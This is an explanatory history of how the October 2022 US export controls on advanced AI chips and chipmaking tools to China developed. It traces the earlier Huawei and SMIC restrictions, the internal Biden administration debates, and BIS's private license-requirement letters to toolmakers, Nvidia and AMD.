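# Origins of the October 2022 US Chip Export Controls, from Huawei to the Nvidia Letters and the Sullivan Speech

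## Huawei and SMIC: the tools and their first use, 2019–2021

On October 7, 2022, the United States barred the sale to China of the most advanced chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and of the machines Chinese factories would need to make their own advanced chips. The rule came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls. It applied to all of China, but BIS had developed much of the legal method earlier, when it restricted two Chinese companies: Huawei, which makes phones and telecoms equipment, and Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's top chip manufacturer.

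### Licenses, lists and nodes

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the US rules on exporting goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. Many items "subject to the EAR" can be exported without a license, meaning BIS's permission for a given sale. Whether an exporter needs one depends on the item, the destination and the customer.

The Entity List restricts exports according to who receives them. It names foreign organizations to which nobody may send items subject to the EAR without a license, including everyday goods that would otherwise need none. Under the legal test restated in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), there must be reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that the organization has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests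 or poses a significant risk of doing so. Officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes the Treasury can add a name by majority vote, but they must be unanimous to remove one or change its terms.

Each entry on the list also carries a policy for reviewing license applications. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker's briefing *SMIC, 60 More Entities Added to the Entity List* (2020), an application reviewed under a "presumption of denial" will probably fail unless the exporter can make a strong case that the sale will not harm national security. Case-by-case review does not begin with that presumption.

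Many companies that sell chips own no factory. They design a circuit with specialized software, much of it American, and send the design to a manufacturer, called a foundry. Huawei's design arm is HiSilicon, and its main foundry in 2019 was Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). SMIC is also a foundry. Foundries buy their chipmaking tools from a few firms, including Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and ASML in the Netherlands. The industry names each generation of manufacturing technology, or node, in nanometers (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced nodes.

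### Huawei's listing in 2019

BIS put Huawei and 68 of its non-US affiliates on the Entity List on May 16, 2019, citing a federal indictment that accused the company of breaking US law and deceiving investigators. It added 46 more affiliates that August. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) announced a temporary general license that eased the restrictions for 90 days from May 20, letting suppliers continue to support existing networks and phones. Repeated extensions kept the license in effect until August 2020.

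The larger weakness was geographic. The listing largely stopped the flow of American-made items, but many of Huawei's suppliers had supply chains spread around the world, as a law firm's note, Skadden's *Commerce Department’s New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design* (2020), pointed out. An Entity Listing bites only on items subject to the EAR. For a product made and kept outside the United States there were two main ways to fall under those rules in 2019:

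- The *de minimis* rule covered a foreign product if controlled US-origin content made up more than a set share of its value, usually 25 percent.
- The foreign direct product rule (FDPR) covered certain goods that a company made abroad by using US technology or software, whatever their content. At that time it reached only technology and goods that Washington controlled for national security reasons.

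Kevin Wolf, a former head of export controls at Commerce, explained in The Star's *US companies find legal ways around Trump's Huawei blacklist* (2019) that goods made overseas from less sensitive US technology were not subject to the Entity List restrictions. Micron, an American memory chip maker, resumed shipping some products to Huawei within weeks. Euronews (2019) reported that its chief executive told investors those products were "not subject to export administration regulations and entity list restrictions". TSMC told reporters that it expected no major change in its shipments. The Taipei Times (2019) reported that TSMC's products contained less than 25 percent US content.

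The Star concluded that national security hawks in the Trump administration had misunderstood the existing rules when they pushed for the listing. This is an inference about what officials were thinking, but it fits later events reasonably well. A year later Keith Krach, an under secretary at the State Department, publicly complained that Huawei had "benefited from a loophole" that let it keep producing its own chips with US design software and manufacturing equipment.

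### The foreign direct product rule, version by version

Under the 2019 rules, TSMC could make a phone processor in Taiwan on a production line full of American machines, from a HiSilicon design created with American software, and ship it to Huawei without US permission. The machines stayed in the factory, so they did not count toward the chip's US content. The older FDPR applied only if the US technology was of a controlled class, the foreign product was also of a controlled class, and the product was going to one of certain countries. An ordinary commercial phone chip did not meet the second condition.

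BIS rewrote the rule with effect from May 15, 2020. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) kept the older version and added a new control for companies whose Entity List entry carries a "footnote 1". These were initially Huawei and 114 affiliates, including HiSilicon. A long list of US electronics, computer and telecoms technology and software could trigger the new control, even if it was not sensitive enough for national security controls. According to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020), the list included classes that only the United States controls.

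The new control had two limbs, (a) and (b), and both turned on whether the work was Huawei's own.

Limb (a) covered anything Huawei itself produced or developed with the listed US technology or software. BIS gave the example of a circuit design made with American design software. HiSilicon's design for the phone processor therefore came under the EAR, even if no American was involved.

Limb (b) covered an item that met two conditions. First, the foreign plant that made it, or equipment essential to making it, had to be the direct product of listed US technology or software. Second, the item had to be the product of Huawei's software or technology, as a chip made to a Huawei design is. BIS counted testing machines as essential equipment, and a tool built from the listed US technology counted whether it was made in the United States or abroad. The HiSilicon processor met both conditions, so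 TSMC now needed a license to deliver it to Huawei, and any application faced a presumption of denial.

Chips already in production on May 15 could still ship until September 14, 2020. TSMC did not wait to see how BIS would handle applications. By May 18, the Nikkei Asian Review had reported that TSMC had halted new Huawei orders, according to Silicon Republic's *TSMC cuts off chip orders from Huawei due to new US restrictions* (2020).

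The May rule did not stop Huawei from buying standard chips that a company outside the United States had designed for general sale. TSMC could make these chips on the same line with the same American machines, because the designs were not Huawei's. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright spotted this gap straight away in *US restricts export to Huawei of certain items*. Huawei could lose its own processors and still make phones with other companies' chips.

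BIS closed this route on August 17, 2020, in the same rule that added 38 more affiliates to the list and ended the temporary general license. The rule removed the requirement that Huawei had designed or developed the item. A foreign-made chip now needed a license if it came from a plant using the specified equipment and the seller knew either that the chip would go into something Huawei produced, purchased or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the deal, even as a middleman. This applied to standard chips, even when the buyer was a different company that would solder them onto a board for Huawei. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller could not avoid the requirement by not asking.

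The HiSilicon processor remained subject to the controls throughout, but the August revision made this easier to prove because no one had to establish whether the design was Huawei's anymore. Chip companies had complained to BIS that this was hard to tell, since a modern chip has many designers at many stages.

Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross gave the reason in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Further Restricts Huawei Access to U.S. Technology* (2020), saying Huawei had "worked through third parties to harness U.S. technology". An industry association asked BIS to exempt old technology, such as 28 nm or 130 nm analog chips. BIS refused because it wanted to review every transaction. It made one concession that proved important, agreeing to review applications case by case when a foreign-made item could support telecoms equipment only below the level of 5G, the newest mobile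 standard.

These changes gave Washington leverage over almost any advanced foundry, because chips made with American tools now fell under US law if the customer was on the relevant list. (The United States used the same method against Russia in 2022.) The changes did not restrict the sale of chipmaking tools from the United States, as Akin Gump observed of the May version.

### SMIC and the 10 nm line

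After Huawei lost access to TSMC, it had good reason to look for a foundry in China, and SMIC was the obvious candidate. BIS first acted privately, sending certain exporters "is-informed" letters on September 25, 2020. BIS uses such letters to require an individual company to get a license for named exports without issuing a public rule. Hughes Hubbard's *Commerce Adds Seventy-Seven Parties to Export Blacklist* (2020) describes these letters, which treated SMIC as a military end user.

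The public listing followed on December 18, 2020, a month before the Trump administration left office, and covered SMIC and ten related entities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2020) gives two grounds: China's doctrine of military-civil fusion, under which civilian industry serves the armed forces, and evidence that SMIC had dealings with "entities of concern" in China's military industry. The rule does not describe that evidence, but on a press call that day a Commerce official called it "hard evidence" that SMIC's clients were using its chips to support the Chinese military. The official also said months of talks with the company had produced no solution, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Adds 77 Entities to Entity List, Including China's SMIC*. The reasons given for listing SMIC did not include AI.

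BIS then set a presumption of denial for exports to SMIC of items "uniquely required" to make chips at 10 nm or below, including extreme ultraviolet (EUV) technology, which uses very short-wavelength light to print the finest patterns. It would review all other items case by case. SMIC was mostly producing at older nodes then, and an official on the call described the policy as "a forward-looking technology redline," saying the company would certainly need a US tool to reach production at 10 nm.

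The word "uniquely" narrowed the rule, because a factory moving to a finer node keeps most of its machines and adds a few. An etching or thin-film deposition machine that works at both 14 nm and 7 nm is required at 7 nm, but not uniquely, so it fell under the more lenient policy. Representative Michael McCaul and Senator Marco Rubio, both Republicans, made this objection within three days, in a letter published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2020). Citing public remarks by TSMC, they said SMIC could reuse nearly 95 percent of tools from older generations. The figure is second-hand and comes from critics, but an industry analyst, Handel Jones, made the same point about 14 nm and 7 nm tools to the Wall Street Journal, according to Taiwan News. The stricter policy clearly covered EUV machines, but BIS never said what else it covered, and Hughes Hubbard warned that exporters would struggle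 to work out which policy applied to them.

SMIC announced that the listing had no material adverse effect on its short-term operations. McCaul and Rubio wanted three changes: a threshold of 16 nm, the words "capable of producing" in place of "uniquely required", and an FDPR for SMIC like the one for Huawei, so that toolmakers could not supply the company from factories abroad. The second would have mattered most, because it would have extended the control from a short list of specialized machines to most of a modern production line. BIS kept its wording and did not move its threshold for toolmakers from 10 nm to 14 nm until 2022.

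The case for BIS's narrow restriction is that it spared American toolmakers the loss of a large market in older chips while still withholding EUV. But a license for a 14 nm production line works only if the buyer keeps its promise not to make 7 nm chips on the same equipment. The restriction did not stop SMIC from later making 7 nm chips for a Huawei phone, the Mate 60 Pro. McCaul (2024) inferred from this that BIS had probably approved enough licenses for SMIC to stockpile what it needed, though he had no proof.

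### What BIS approved

On November 9, 2020 McCaul, then the top Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, had asked BIS for licensing data on every Chinese company on the Entity List. A log attached to a later letter by McCaul (2023) shows that BIS replied on May 18, 2021, and for Huawei and SMIC only. The committee voted to release the figures that October. They run from the day of the request to April 20, 2021, and so cover the last ten weeks of the Trump administration and the first three months of Biden's. The fullest breakdown is in Foley Hoag's *BIS Releases Statistics on Export Licenses to Huawei and SMIC*:

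| | Huawei | SMIC |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 169 | 206 |
| Approved | 113 ($61.4 billion) | 188 ($41.9 billion) |
| Returned without action | 48 ($29.8 billion) | 17 ($1.2 billion) |
| Denied | 2 ($57.4 million) | 1 ($57.4 million) |

McCaul linked the approvals to that week's news of a Chinese hypersonic weapon test and called for "more transparency and stricter enforcement", as quoted in Bloomberg's *Huawei and SMIC Scored Billions in U.S. Licenses, Lawmakers Say*. Rubio blamed President Biden. BIS correctly answered that the licensing policy dated from the Trump administration and that the Biden administration had kept it. It also called the data "an arbitrary snapshot in time" that risked politicizing the process.

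BIS's better argument was that an approved license permits a sale but doesn't require one. The department told Reuters that licenses generally last four years and that only around half are used, according to Deccan Herald's *Huawei, SMIC suppliers received billions worth of licenses for US goods*. The $103 billion is therefore a ceiling on what the two companies might have bought over several years, not a measure of six months of trade. Most of the licenses, 80 of the 113 for Huawei and 121 of the 188 for SMIC, were also for goods that needed one only because of who was buying. VnExpress' *US approved 192 licenses for exports to blacklisted Chinese firms* reports a later BIS statement that exporters tend to apply when they expect to succeed. These points are fair, but 67 of SMIC's licenses, more than a third, were for items that were sensitive in their own right.

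Reported approval rates for Huawei differ because they use different denominators. The usual figure, 69 percent, is 113 approvals out of the 163 applications that BIS had approved, returned or denied. Out of all 169 applications received, the rate is 67 percent. For SMIC, BIS had approved, returned or denied all 206 applications, so the rate is 91 percent either way.

The denial rates cause the most confusion. McCaul's statement that BIS denied fewer than 1 percent of applications is true for SMIC alone (0.5 percent) and for the two companies together (0.8 percent), but not for Huawei alone (1.2 percent). The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul Oversight Request Examines Effectiveness of New BIS Rules* applies it to the two companies together. A denial rate of 8 percent, sometimes cited beside these figures, comes from later data on listed Chinese companies in general, released with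 the committee's *BIS Approved More Than $23B Tech Licenses Blacklisted Companies*.

These rates exclude applications that BIS returned without action. Foley Hoag's lawyers thought that some of these lacked information and that exporters had probably withdrawn others because they sensed opposition. If so, a return often amounted to a refusal. Returned applications made up almost a third of the total value for Huawei, so BIS was considerably less permissive toward the company than its two denials suggest. The share was under 3 percent for SMIC, so counting returns as refusals would not make BIS look much stricter there.

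SMIC's one denied application was worth $57,408,000, and Huawei's two together were worth $57,408,002. Most likely, one denied application named both companies and was listed under each. If so, some approvals may also be listed under both and counted twice in the $103 billion total.

Foley Hoag's lawyers also wrote that both companies were supposed to face a presumption of denial and that the reality was "just the opposite". This misreads the policy, at least for SMIC, where the presumption applied only to the "uniquely required" items. For Huawei, BIS had promised case-by-case review of foreign-made items below the 5G level, and Hughes Hubbard reported in December 2020 that BIS was generally granting licenses for anything that did not support 5G. The high approval rates mostly resulted from the written policy. An unnamed former Commerce official from the Trump years defended the results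 to Reuters, saying that the aim had been to keep leading-edge technology from the two companies without needless harm to other US exports, and that the policy had succeeded.

In a March 2022 letter, Rubio and McCaul (2022) accepted that the listing was hampering SMIC's most advanced work but saw "little to no effect on its overall production capability", pointing to a 39 percent rise in its sales during 2021. Chips were in short supply worldwide that year, however, so SMIC might have grown under almost any rule. Rubio and McCaul repeated their requests of December 2020 and noted press reports that, a year after the listing, the Biden administration had still not decided whether to block more sales to the company.

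## How the Biden administration planned the controls, 2021 to mid-2022

In March 2022, while Rubio and McCaul were still pressing for tighter limits on SMIC, White House officials were already planning a much broader measure that covered all of China. Several of them had argued for parts of it in print before joining the government.

### The proposals of 2020 and 2021

Much of the written groundwork came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group that Georgetown University set up in 2019. *Agile Alliances* (Imbrie, Fedasiuk and colleagues, 2020) listed ten things the United States could do with its allies on AI. One was to "exploit hardware chokepoints" by coordinating export controls to keep China dependent on imported AI chips. Washington would work with the Netherlands and Japan on photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon,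 and with Japan on several other kinds of tool. The United States, Taiwan and South Korea, whose companies owned every plant making leading-edge AI chips at scale, would then agree on terms for selling those chips to China. Tarun Chhabra, later a central figure in the White House, was one of the paper's five authors.

Two months later, *Maintaining China's Dependence on Democracies for Advanced Computer Chips* (Khan and Flynn 2020) developed the idea in more detail. American, Dutch and Japanese firms held over 90 percent of the world market for chipmaking tools, and China made about 2 percent. Khan and Flynn wanted the three governments to normally refuse export licenses for the tools their firms dominated, starting with photolithography machines able to make chips at 45 nm or below. Governments already required licenses for those machines but usually granted them. Khan and Flynn estimated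 that as the machines already in China wore out, China's share of world chipmaking capacity would fall from 15.2 to 10.6 percent, or from 3 to 0.2 percent after weighting for chip quality. The proposal was far stricter on tools than anything BIS adopted in 2022.

They were much softer on chips. They wanted the democracies to keep selling chips to China for peaceful commercial use and to withhold them only from the military and the surveillance apparatus, because a general ban would push Chinese buyers toward Chinese factories. CSET's *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains* has the same aim of keeping China dependent on imported advanced chips.

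Ben Buchanan's contribution was about AI more than factories. CSET's *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which he wrote in the summer of 2020, reduces the competition to data, algorithms and computing power. He later explained in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that he wanted Washington to shift its focus from data to computing power. He had in mind the "scaling laws", a finding that AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power. If that held, whoever controlled chips would have some control over the pace of AI.

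In its 2021 report, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created to study AI and US security, also recommended export controls on China to keep the US two chip generations ahead. Chris McGuire, who led research at the commission, told The Wire China in 2025 that its staff had seen a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, and that the Trump administration had shown that there were legal tools to exploit it.

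By 2021 Chhabra, Khan, Buchanan and McGuire had joined the administration, along with CSET's director, Jason Matheny. A Carnegie Endowment history of Biden's China policy (2026), based on interviews with 33 former officials, gives their posts. Matheny oversaw technology policy from a joint position at the National Security Council (NSC) and the White House science office. Chhabra ran the NSC's technology directorate, a new unit created by Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. McGuire also worked there, and he led the search for chokepoints and legal authority to use them with Chhabra and the NSC's economists.

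### Why tools alone were not enough

Biden's team had orders to start work on controls on chipmaking tools as early as the presidential transition, according to The Wire China. The administration extended that plan to AI chips, using the foreign direct product rule (FDPR) to stop companies in other countries from supplying what American companies could not.

This was a bigger change than the word "extension" suggests. Under the 2020 proposals, Chinese companies would have kept buying American chips, while Chinese factories would have lacked both machines and customers. Washington could have cut off any buyer that worked for the military, but that approach depended on telling military buyers from civilian ones. Gregory Allen, a former Defense Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argued in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* that this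 had already failed. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputer centers, including the National University of Defense Technology. Shell companies bought the processors instead, and the university used them to build new world-leading supercomputers. Allen argued that under military-civil fusion, only ending all sales could keep the best chips from the military.

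If Buchanan was right about computing power, the original plan also had a gap. A control on tools would have held back China's chip factories, but Chinese AI companies could still have bought imported chips, which train AI models just as well as domestic ones.

Chhabra has since argued against the idea of keeping China dependent on American technology. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, recorded in September 2025, he said that after the first Trump administration's actions against the telecoms companies Huawei and ZTE, China's leaders would never again rely on American technology. He said China typically buys a product until it can make it, then expels the American supplier and competes for the supplier's world market. By then Chhabra worked for Anthropic, an AI company that favors chip controls, so he was not a neutral witness. But his argument does answer Khan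 and Flynn's case for selling chips, because if China meant to replace American chips anyway, continued sales would not give the United States lasting leverage.

A ban on chips alone had the opposite weakness, because it would hand Nvidia's Chinese customers to Chinese designers, along with the revenue to catch up. Nvidia made about 95 percent of the AI chips sold in China, by one estimate that Allen cites. Allen argued that the two controls had to be combined. The FDPR stops foreign foundries from making high-end AI chips for Chinese designers, and the control on tools stops Chinese foundries from taking over the work. Imposing both gave up the leverage that Khan and Flynn had wanted to keep, because the US could no longer threaten to cut off sales it had already banned.

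### Weapons, surveillance and AI

BIS publicly justified the controls as a way to restrict China's ability to build advanced military systems, including weapons of mass destruction, to make faster and more accurate military decisions, and to "commit human rights abuses", as quoted in *The Right Time For Chip Export Controls* (Rasser and Wolf, 2022). In October 2022, the New York Times reported similar concerns inside the government, in an article republished by the NZ Herald. It said that, according to intelligence reports, China was using supercomputers and AI to develop stealth and hypersonic weapons and to try to break the US government's most secure encryption.

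Former officials now give AI a much more central role. Chhabra told ChinaTalk that the development of language models was "a big focus" in 2022, but that nuclear modeling and weapons design were the easiest uses for people to understand. He added that chips do serve those purposes, but "not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls", which suggests the controls could do little about the example that persuaded people.

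Buchanan's account differs somewhat. He agrees that officials publicly justified the policy by talking about nuclear weapons and codebreaking, but he told ChinaTalk that "everything in that justification is completely true" and that it was sufficient without any belief in very powerful AI. The two men agree that they were interested in AI themselves, but disagree about how far the weapons argument could justify the policy on its own.

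The officials the Carnegie Endowment interviewed went further and described the controls as essential to winning a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work. The NSC team assumed an exponential relationship between computing power and AI capability, so a small restriction early on would have large effects later, and each year of delay would have serious consequences. Chhabra has also raised a more specific worry. Chinese cloud companies already sell computing and cybersecurity services to the country's security agencies, and he expects them to bundle AI with those services.

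All these recollections date from after November 2022, when the release of ChatGPT drew wide attention to AI, and people tend to overstate their own foresight. But Buchanan had already published his argument about computing power in 2020. Khan and Flynn named hypersonic weapons, nuclear weapons and surveillance alongside AI that same year, so the weapons motive wasn't invented later either.

The weapons argument also had a legal use. Part of the October 7 rule bars Americans from servicing advanced chip factories in China. Rasser and Wolf explain that BIS based this ban on its power to stop Americans from supporting the development of weapons of mass destruction, and in effect treated help with advanced chips as that kind of support. BIS therefore needed the weapons rationale to write that part of the rule, whatever weight officials gave to AI in private.

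### Which came first, China or Russia

The main dates come from interviews:

- In the summer of 2021 the NSC's Principals Committee, which brings together the main cabinet members on security, approved an internal technology strategy paper, according to the Carnegie Endowment. An initial plan for the controls was ready late that year.
- At a Christmas party in 2021, two people told The Wire China, Sullivan asked why the United States would not do to Russia what it was already planning to do to China.
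- Biden had signed off on the China controls by early 2022, also according to The Wire China.
- In February 2022 Russia invaded Ukraine, and the United States immediately applied the FDPR to it.
- That spring, the New York Times reported, senior officials described the China plan to American executives.

The New York Times wrote that the China effort gained momentum in 2022 as Washington tested its economic weapons on Russia. The Wire China reported instead that the China plan shaped the sanctions on Russia. Both accounts could be true. Officials could have applied a method from the China plan, which existed by late 2021, to Russia, and the method's apparent success could then have helped them win support for the plan. The New York Times did not claim that the plan began with the invasion. It also reported that the war made a Chinese attack on Taiwan seem more real to US officials.

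Two people's memory of a remark at a party almost four years earlier is weak evidence. The Carnegie Endowment's date for the first plan supports it, but the two sources may not be independent, because Carnegie thanks Sullivan, Chhabra and McGuire for their help and The Wire China quotes Sullivan and McGuire. If the remark is accurate, it helps to date the change of plan. In October 2022 BIS used the FDPR for chips and supercomputers but not for chipmaking tools, so a China plan that involved the FDPR in December 2021 probably already included chips.

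Biden's approval in early 2022 is harder to reconcile with the Carnegie Endowment's account, in which high-level argument delayed the rule until October. He most likely approved the general direction, and the agencies then spent months working out the exact scope. Either side of the argument could have cited his guidance. Former officials told The Wire China that he wanted the controls narrow and urged his staff to "use a scalpel", but four people recalled that his instruction on technological competition with China in general was to "go for the jugular".

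### The dispute over breadth

Everyone involved accepted that some controls were needed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the NSC, the Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department disagreed with Commerce, the US Trade Representative and the Treasury about how far to go, and the Treasury was the most vocal.

Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and her deputy, Wally Adeyemo, preferred to keep China reliant on American technology for longer. Their officials expected China to catch up whatever Washington did. They thought cutting China off would speed up its chip industry and could leave the United States with less influence over an equally capable China, including in any future negotiation about AI. Khan and Flynn had made a similar argument about chips in 2020, so people from CSET were now arguing against a version of CSET's own published position. They replied that Xi Jinping,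 China's leader, was already replacing American technology, and that in the meantime every chip sold helped China's military and its hackers build AI models faster.

Commerce mattered most, because BIS would have to write and enforce the rule. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo shared much of the Treasury's view, according to the Carnegie Endowment, and had handpicked the head of BIS, Alan Estevez. There is little evidence of what Commerce wanted to leave out in 2021 and 2022, and the clearest example comes from the 2023 revision of the controls. One person told The Wire China that Commerce then proposed letting Nvidia sell China a chip "basically equivalent" to the one it had designed to meet the 2022 limits, and that the White House and three other agencies refused. A former Commerce official gave the same outlet a mixed verdict on Chhabra's team, saying it had taken existing law and "stretched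 the rubber band as far as it could go".

Officials expected the controls to damage relations with Beijing but judged the security gain worth it. They developed the rule in relative secrecy to hide its scale from China, and Chhabra says they kept a diplomatic channel open to explain each step and limit retaliation. The controls also threatened chip companies' sales. China provided 21 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2022, and one NSC official called the company's lobbying a "scorched-earth campaign". The Carnegie Endowment considers the industry's warnings dubious because demand elsewhere was growing and the world's capacity to make chips was limited.

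Its explanation for the toolmakers' greater support, that they had less exposure to the Chinese market, is less convincing. China was already the second-largest importer of American chipmaking tools by late 2018, according to Khan and Flynn, and after October 2022 the three biggest US toolmakers repeatedly wrote to Congress and federal agencies about losing ground to foreign rivals. A person familiar with their discussions gave The Wire China what may be a better explanation: the toolmakers cooperated up to a point, persuaded officials that narrow rules could work, and kept a great deal of business in China.

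Biden eventually sided with the NSC, but the argument slowed the decision and made the rollout more cautious. Officials decided to revise the limits about once a year as chips improved.

### Acting before Japan and the Netherlands

Khan and Flynn's plan assumed that the three toolmaking countries would act together. US officials had been discussing tools with the Dutch and Japanese since Biden's inauguration, according to Rasser and Wolf, and had also consulted South Korea, Israel and Britain. The Dutch were willing to withhold EUV machines and stop sales to military users, but they were not persuaded that ordinary commercial tools posed the same kind of threat. Japan was more sympathetic but had no reason to act first.

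Waiting for the allies would have given Chinese companies more time to buy chips and chipmaking tools before the controls began. Nvidia was about to begin full production of the H100, its most powerful AI chip, and officials wanted a rule in place before Chinese companies could buy it. Chinese chipmakers, expecting controls, were already buying tools far faster than their production required, and each month of talks let them stockpile more. Some US officials also told the New York Times that certain allies wanted similar measures but feared Chinese retaliation, and that an American rule would make things easier for them. Estevez called going alone "a down payment" that showed the allies that Washington had "skin in the game".

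American companies risked losing the sales while China got the machines anyway. Rasser and Wolf warned that Tokyo Electron of Japan and ASM International of the Netherlands (a different company from ASML) could build substitutes for some of the restricted American tools within months, so Chinese factories might have them as early as 2023. Dutch and Japanese engineers could also still service advanced factories that Americans could not. Jessica Chen Weiss, a Cornell professor who had recently worked at the State Department, told the New York Times that sanctions work less well when they divide the United States from its allies, and that they make later coalitions harder to build.

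Other critics thought the chip controls came too soon. The computing power needed to train a leading AI model was doubling about every ten months, so a ban might hurt China more if Washington waited. Rasser and Wolf reasonably doubted this, because researchers were looking for ways to train AI with less computing power and nobody could predict China's progress well enough to pick the best moment.

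The talks sped up after October, and by the end of January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan had agreed to impose similar controls. This supports Estevez's view, although nobody can know what waiting a few more months would have achieved. The Dutch and Japanese controls still covered fewer companies and tools than the American ones and were looser on servicing machines already in China.

A more forceful option was to apply the FDPR to chipmaking tools, as BIS did to chips. Buchanan told ChinaTalk that this could have amounted to a blanket ban on tools for China, in place of negotiations with the Dutch and Japanese. It would have put many Dutch and Japanese machines under US law without the two governments' consent, and probably would have seriously strained relations with them. The administration chose to negotiate, so the October 7 rule did not directly restrict what ASML or Tokyo Electron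 could sell.

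## The letters to toolmakers, Nvidia and AMD, July to September 2022

BIS began restricting some American companies before it published any rule. In July 2022 it sent private is-informed letters to the three big US toolmakers, KLA, Lam Research and Applied Materials, and in late August it sent them to Nvidia and AMD. It had used the same kind of letter with SMIC's suppliers in September 2020.

### How an is-informed letter works

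BIS took its authority for the Nvidia letter from section 744.21 of the EAR, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2022) noted. The current text, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, begins with a general rule that an exporter needs a license for certain listed items if it knows they will go to a military end use or military end user in China. A military end use means building the item into a weapon or other military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police, intelligence agencies and anyone else who aims to support those uses.

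That general rule would have done little to stop AI chip exports, because a company selling to a Chinese internet firm or a reseller usually knows of no military use and, under military-civil fusion, may have no way to find out. Paragraph (b) of the section lets BIS tell an exporter that it needs a license for particular exports of any item because there is an "unacceptable risk" of military use or diversion. BIS judges that risk, whatever the exporter knows. BIS could therefore use a provision about military customers to stop sales to every customer in China.

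The requirement starts when the company gets the notice. BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments, and it can give the notice orally if a signed letter follows within two working days. Only the Deputy Assistant Secretary for Export Administration can give the notice or direct someone else to give it. BIS can also use paragraph (b) to notify everyone through the Federal Register. An individual letter binds only its recipient, because BIS has informed nobody else.

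BIS does not normally publish these letters. In *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*, the text of a BIS briefing on the October 7 rule, Kendler (2022) declined to comment on whether particular letters existed. Most of what outsiders know about the 2022 letters therefore comes from the companies. Lowenstein Sandler wrote that BIS rarely uses such letters, but people outside the government probably have no way to count them.

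### The toolmakers in July

The July letters required the three toolmakers to get a license before shipping equipment to Chinese factories that make chips below 14 nm, according to TechCentral (2022). The threshold for SMIC had been 10 nm since December 2020.

The new 14 nm threshold was probably a smaller change than the decision to restrict tools according to what a factory made. BIS's strict policy on SMIC had covered only that company and only "uniquely required" tools. Under the 2022 letters, an etching machine that works equally well at 28 nm and 7 nm needed a license for any Chinese factory producing below 14 nm, even if BIS had never put the factory's owner on a list.

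This came close to what McCaul and Rubio had asked for in 2020. They had wanted a threshold of 16 nm, which BIS adopted in October when it restricted US tools for Chinese factories making logic chips (processors, as opposed to memory) with advanced transistor designs at "16 nanometers (nm) or 14 nm, or below". Read literally, the earlier limit of "below 14 nm" would have spared a factory whose best process was 14 nm, but the October wording covered it. BIS also added thresholds for the two main kinds of memory chip, which press accounts of the July letters do not mention.

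### Nvidia and AMD in August

BIS informed Nvidia on Friday, August 26. Nvidia made this public the following Wednesday, August 31, in a filing with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US stock market regulator. Mejia (2022), in *NVIDIA (NVDA) exports to China have new U.S. government-imposed license requirements*, reprints the main paragraph. The requirement took effect immediately for exports to China, including Hong Kong, and to Russia. It covered:

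- the A100, Nvidia's data center chip of 2020, and a related product, the A100X;
- the H100, the A100's forthcoming successor;
- Nvidia's DGX computers and any other system containing an A100 or H100;
- any future Nvidia chip that reached thresholds "roughly equivalent to the A100" in both peak performance and chip-to-chip data rate, and any system containing one;
- technology to support or develop any of these products.

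Nvidia said the government's reason was the risk that the products might go to a military end use or end user in China or Russia. This wording follows section 744.21, and BIS had to find such a risk to use that section, so the wording is weak evidence of what else officials had in mind. Including Russia made little commercial difference because Nvidia did not sell to customers there.

On August 24, two days before the notice, Nvidia had given investors its sales forecast for the quarter. Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million* (2022) quotes Nvidia's statement that the forecast included about $400 million in potential sales to China that the requirement might affect. That was roughly a tenth of its data center revenue in the previous quarter. The figure is the amount at risk, not a forecast of losses, since Nvidia would have lost all of it only if it failed to get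 licenses and Chinese customers did not want its unrestricted chips.

The letter, meant to keep the H100 from Chinese buyers, could also have delayed the chip for everyone else. Nvidia relied on work in China to finish the H100, and it now needed a license to send samples or technical data there, just as it did for sales. The company warned that it might not complete the chip on time, might be unable to support existing A100 customers, and might have to move some operations out of China.

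The government removed most of this threat within a day. On September 1 Nvidia reported three permissions, which Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Gets US Govt Approval for H100 Circuit Exports* (2022) also lists:

- It could make the exports and transfers needed to continue developing the H100. Nvidia gave no end date for this permission.
- It could make the exports needed to support US customers of the A100 until March 1, 2023.
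- It could fill and ship A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility until September 1, 2023.

None of these let Nvidia sell the chips to a customer in China without a license. Its shares recovered some of their losses but were still down about 3.6 percent before the market opened. The quick fix suggests that BIS had not meant to hold up the H100, and perhaps had not known how much of the work took place in China. Nvidia later moved some of its testing and distribution out of China and Hong Kong anyway.

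McGregor (2022) reported on September 1, in *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales*, that AMD had also disclosed new limits. In a question submitted to BIS for its October briefing, a company listed the affected AMD chips as the MI250 and MI250X. It did not list AMD's older MI100.

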